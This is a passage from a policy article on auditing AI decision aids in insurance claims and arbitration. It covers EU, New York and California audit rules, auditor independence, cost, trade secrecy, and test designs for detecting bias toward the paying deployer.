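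The final law's new section on arbitrators doesn't specify what happens to an award if the arbitrator breaks the rule, a gap ComplexDiscovery pointed out before the governor signed the bill. The section also doesn't require arbitrators to keep the aid's drafts, so a losing party may have no way to show that the arbitrator simply signed one.

### Audit duties in Europe and New York

The European Union's AI Act classes software as high-risk if it helps a court apply the law to the facts, or does similar work in arbitration or other alternatives to court. Software that helps an insurer decide claims may fall outside the high-risk list, because the entry on private insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

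For systems on the list, the Act requires lifelong risk management, human oversight and automatic logs. But deployers need to keep the logs for only six months, which is too short to study drift. Vendors of dispute-resolution systems can also generally certify their own compliance without an outside body. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) reported a planned delay to December 2, 2027, and the amendment delaying them took effect in July.

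Dussert proposes having AI judges score a system's answers continuously, arguing that a single audit can't show that the system still complies months later, because its users and uses change. In a test on 49 labelled examples, four small models agreed with the labels only 51.5% to 69.1% of the time. Changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 points. An auditor could use such a monitor to decide when to look more closely, but it would need much better judges to replace the audit.

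Since 2023, New York City has required a recent independent audit, and a published summary of it, from employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Such an audit would not show whether a decision aid favours the company that pays for it, but the city's experience does show how companies respond when they can decide whether the law covers them.

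In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer that decides its tool isn't covered doesn't have to publish anything. When the state comptroller later reviewed the city's enforcement, the comptroller's staff found at least 17 apparent violations among 32 companies where city officials had found one. A law on decision aids would work better if every deployer had to declare which aid it uses, even when it claims an exemption.

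### Who picks and pays the auditor

New York's employers choose and pay their own auditors, and California's new audit laws also allow this. The laws make California the third state with an official framework for AI audits, after Connecticut and Virginia, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

One of the laws, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a state agency approve independent organisations to assess AI systems. Companies can choose whether to be assessed. Those that do may pay the organisation at market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result.

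The ban on payment by result stops the crudest pressure, but an auditor could still try to please the company in order to be hired again, as the brokerage arbitrators do in Egan and colleagues' model.

The other law creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state law, and anyone can report them for misconduct. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job with the client while taking part in the audit, and a general rule against interests that could impair independence, so an auditor could apparently start negotiating for a job as soon as the audit ends.

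A stronger arrangement would take the choice of auditor away from the companies. A regulator could collect a fee from all vendors, assign auditors at random and have someone else repeat part of their work, much as in the Gujarat reform. Policyholders' groups could help decide which kinds of claim to test, since the vendor knows which kinds its product handles well and could favor those.

A register that lists each auditor's expertise would let the regulator draw at random from only qualified firms, which would help if vendors object that a randomly chosen auditor won't understand their product. A more serious problem is that the government sometimes deploys the tool or benefits from refusals, as with ICE's detention tool and Medicare's WISeR programme. The agency then has the same conflict of interest as an insurer, so a court or the legislature's own auditors would be a better choice.

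### Cost and secrecy

Audits can be expensive, although the cost per claim may be small for a large insurer. If panel members charge $200 a file, having them decide 400 files again costs $80,000, or $8 a claim for an insurer with 10,000 claims a year. An insurer with 500 claims a year would pay $160 a claim, so small deployers might have to share an audit of the product they all use and separately test only their own settings. Overseeing auditors also costs money. California's agency estimated that running the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), though the estimate was for an earlier version of the bill.

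Claims files contain medical and financial details that an insurer can't simply hand over. An auditor can work on the insurer's computers, remove names where the test allows it, and take away only the totals.

Vendors will also say that their prompts, thresholds and training data are trade secrets. This is a reason to limit who sees them, but an auditor bound to secrecy can examine them without making them public. Under California's voluntary scheme, an approved organisation may black out trade secrets in its annual report to the state, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

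The auditor could publish the results without revealing the recipe. A vendor's competitors would learn little from a statement that its aid favours the insurers that pay for it by 4 points, given with the number of files and the margin of error. If the auditor can't publish even that, policyholders won't know whether the aid favours insurers, just as they didn't with Colossus.

### Which design finds which bias

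An auditor with a limited budget should begin with the changes the deployer or vendor can most easily make. The auditor can quickly test a new prompt or threshold if they have the old one. The vendor's choice among versions is harder to detect because the product may have changed for every customer at once and the vendor may have deleted the versions it rejected.

An aid may treat everyone alike and still favor whoever argues better, so the effect of better advocacy needs a separate test. The auditor could offer a randomly chosen half of policyholders help with writing their claims and see whether they win more often than the rest. If they do, the help may have supplied missing evidence or only improved the prose. A panel that sees only the evidence in each file can help tell which.

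| What helps the deployer win | Test on controlled files | Check on live decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Swap the paying party, then compare the deployer's prompt with the standard one | Assign claims at random to either prompt |
| Thresholds | Run the same requests at the old and new settings | Assign requests at random to either setting and follow them to the final decision |
| Training | Compare the tuned and untuned versions | Assign claims at random to either version, and have a panel decide a sample again to find habits both share |
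| Version choice | Run a frozen case set on every version, including rejected ones | Have a panel decide a random sample again |
| Better advocacy | Rewrite both sides' arguments to the same standard | Offer a random half of policyholders help with their claims |
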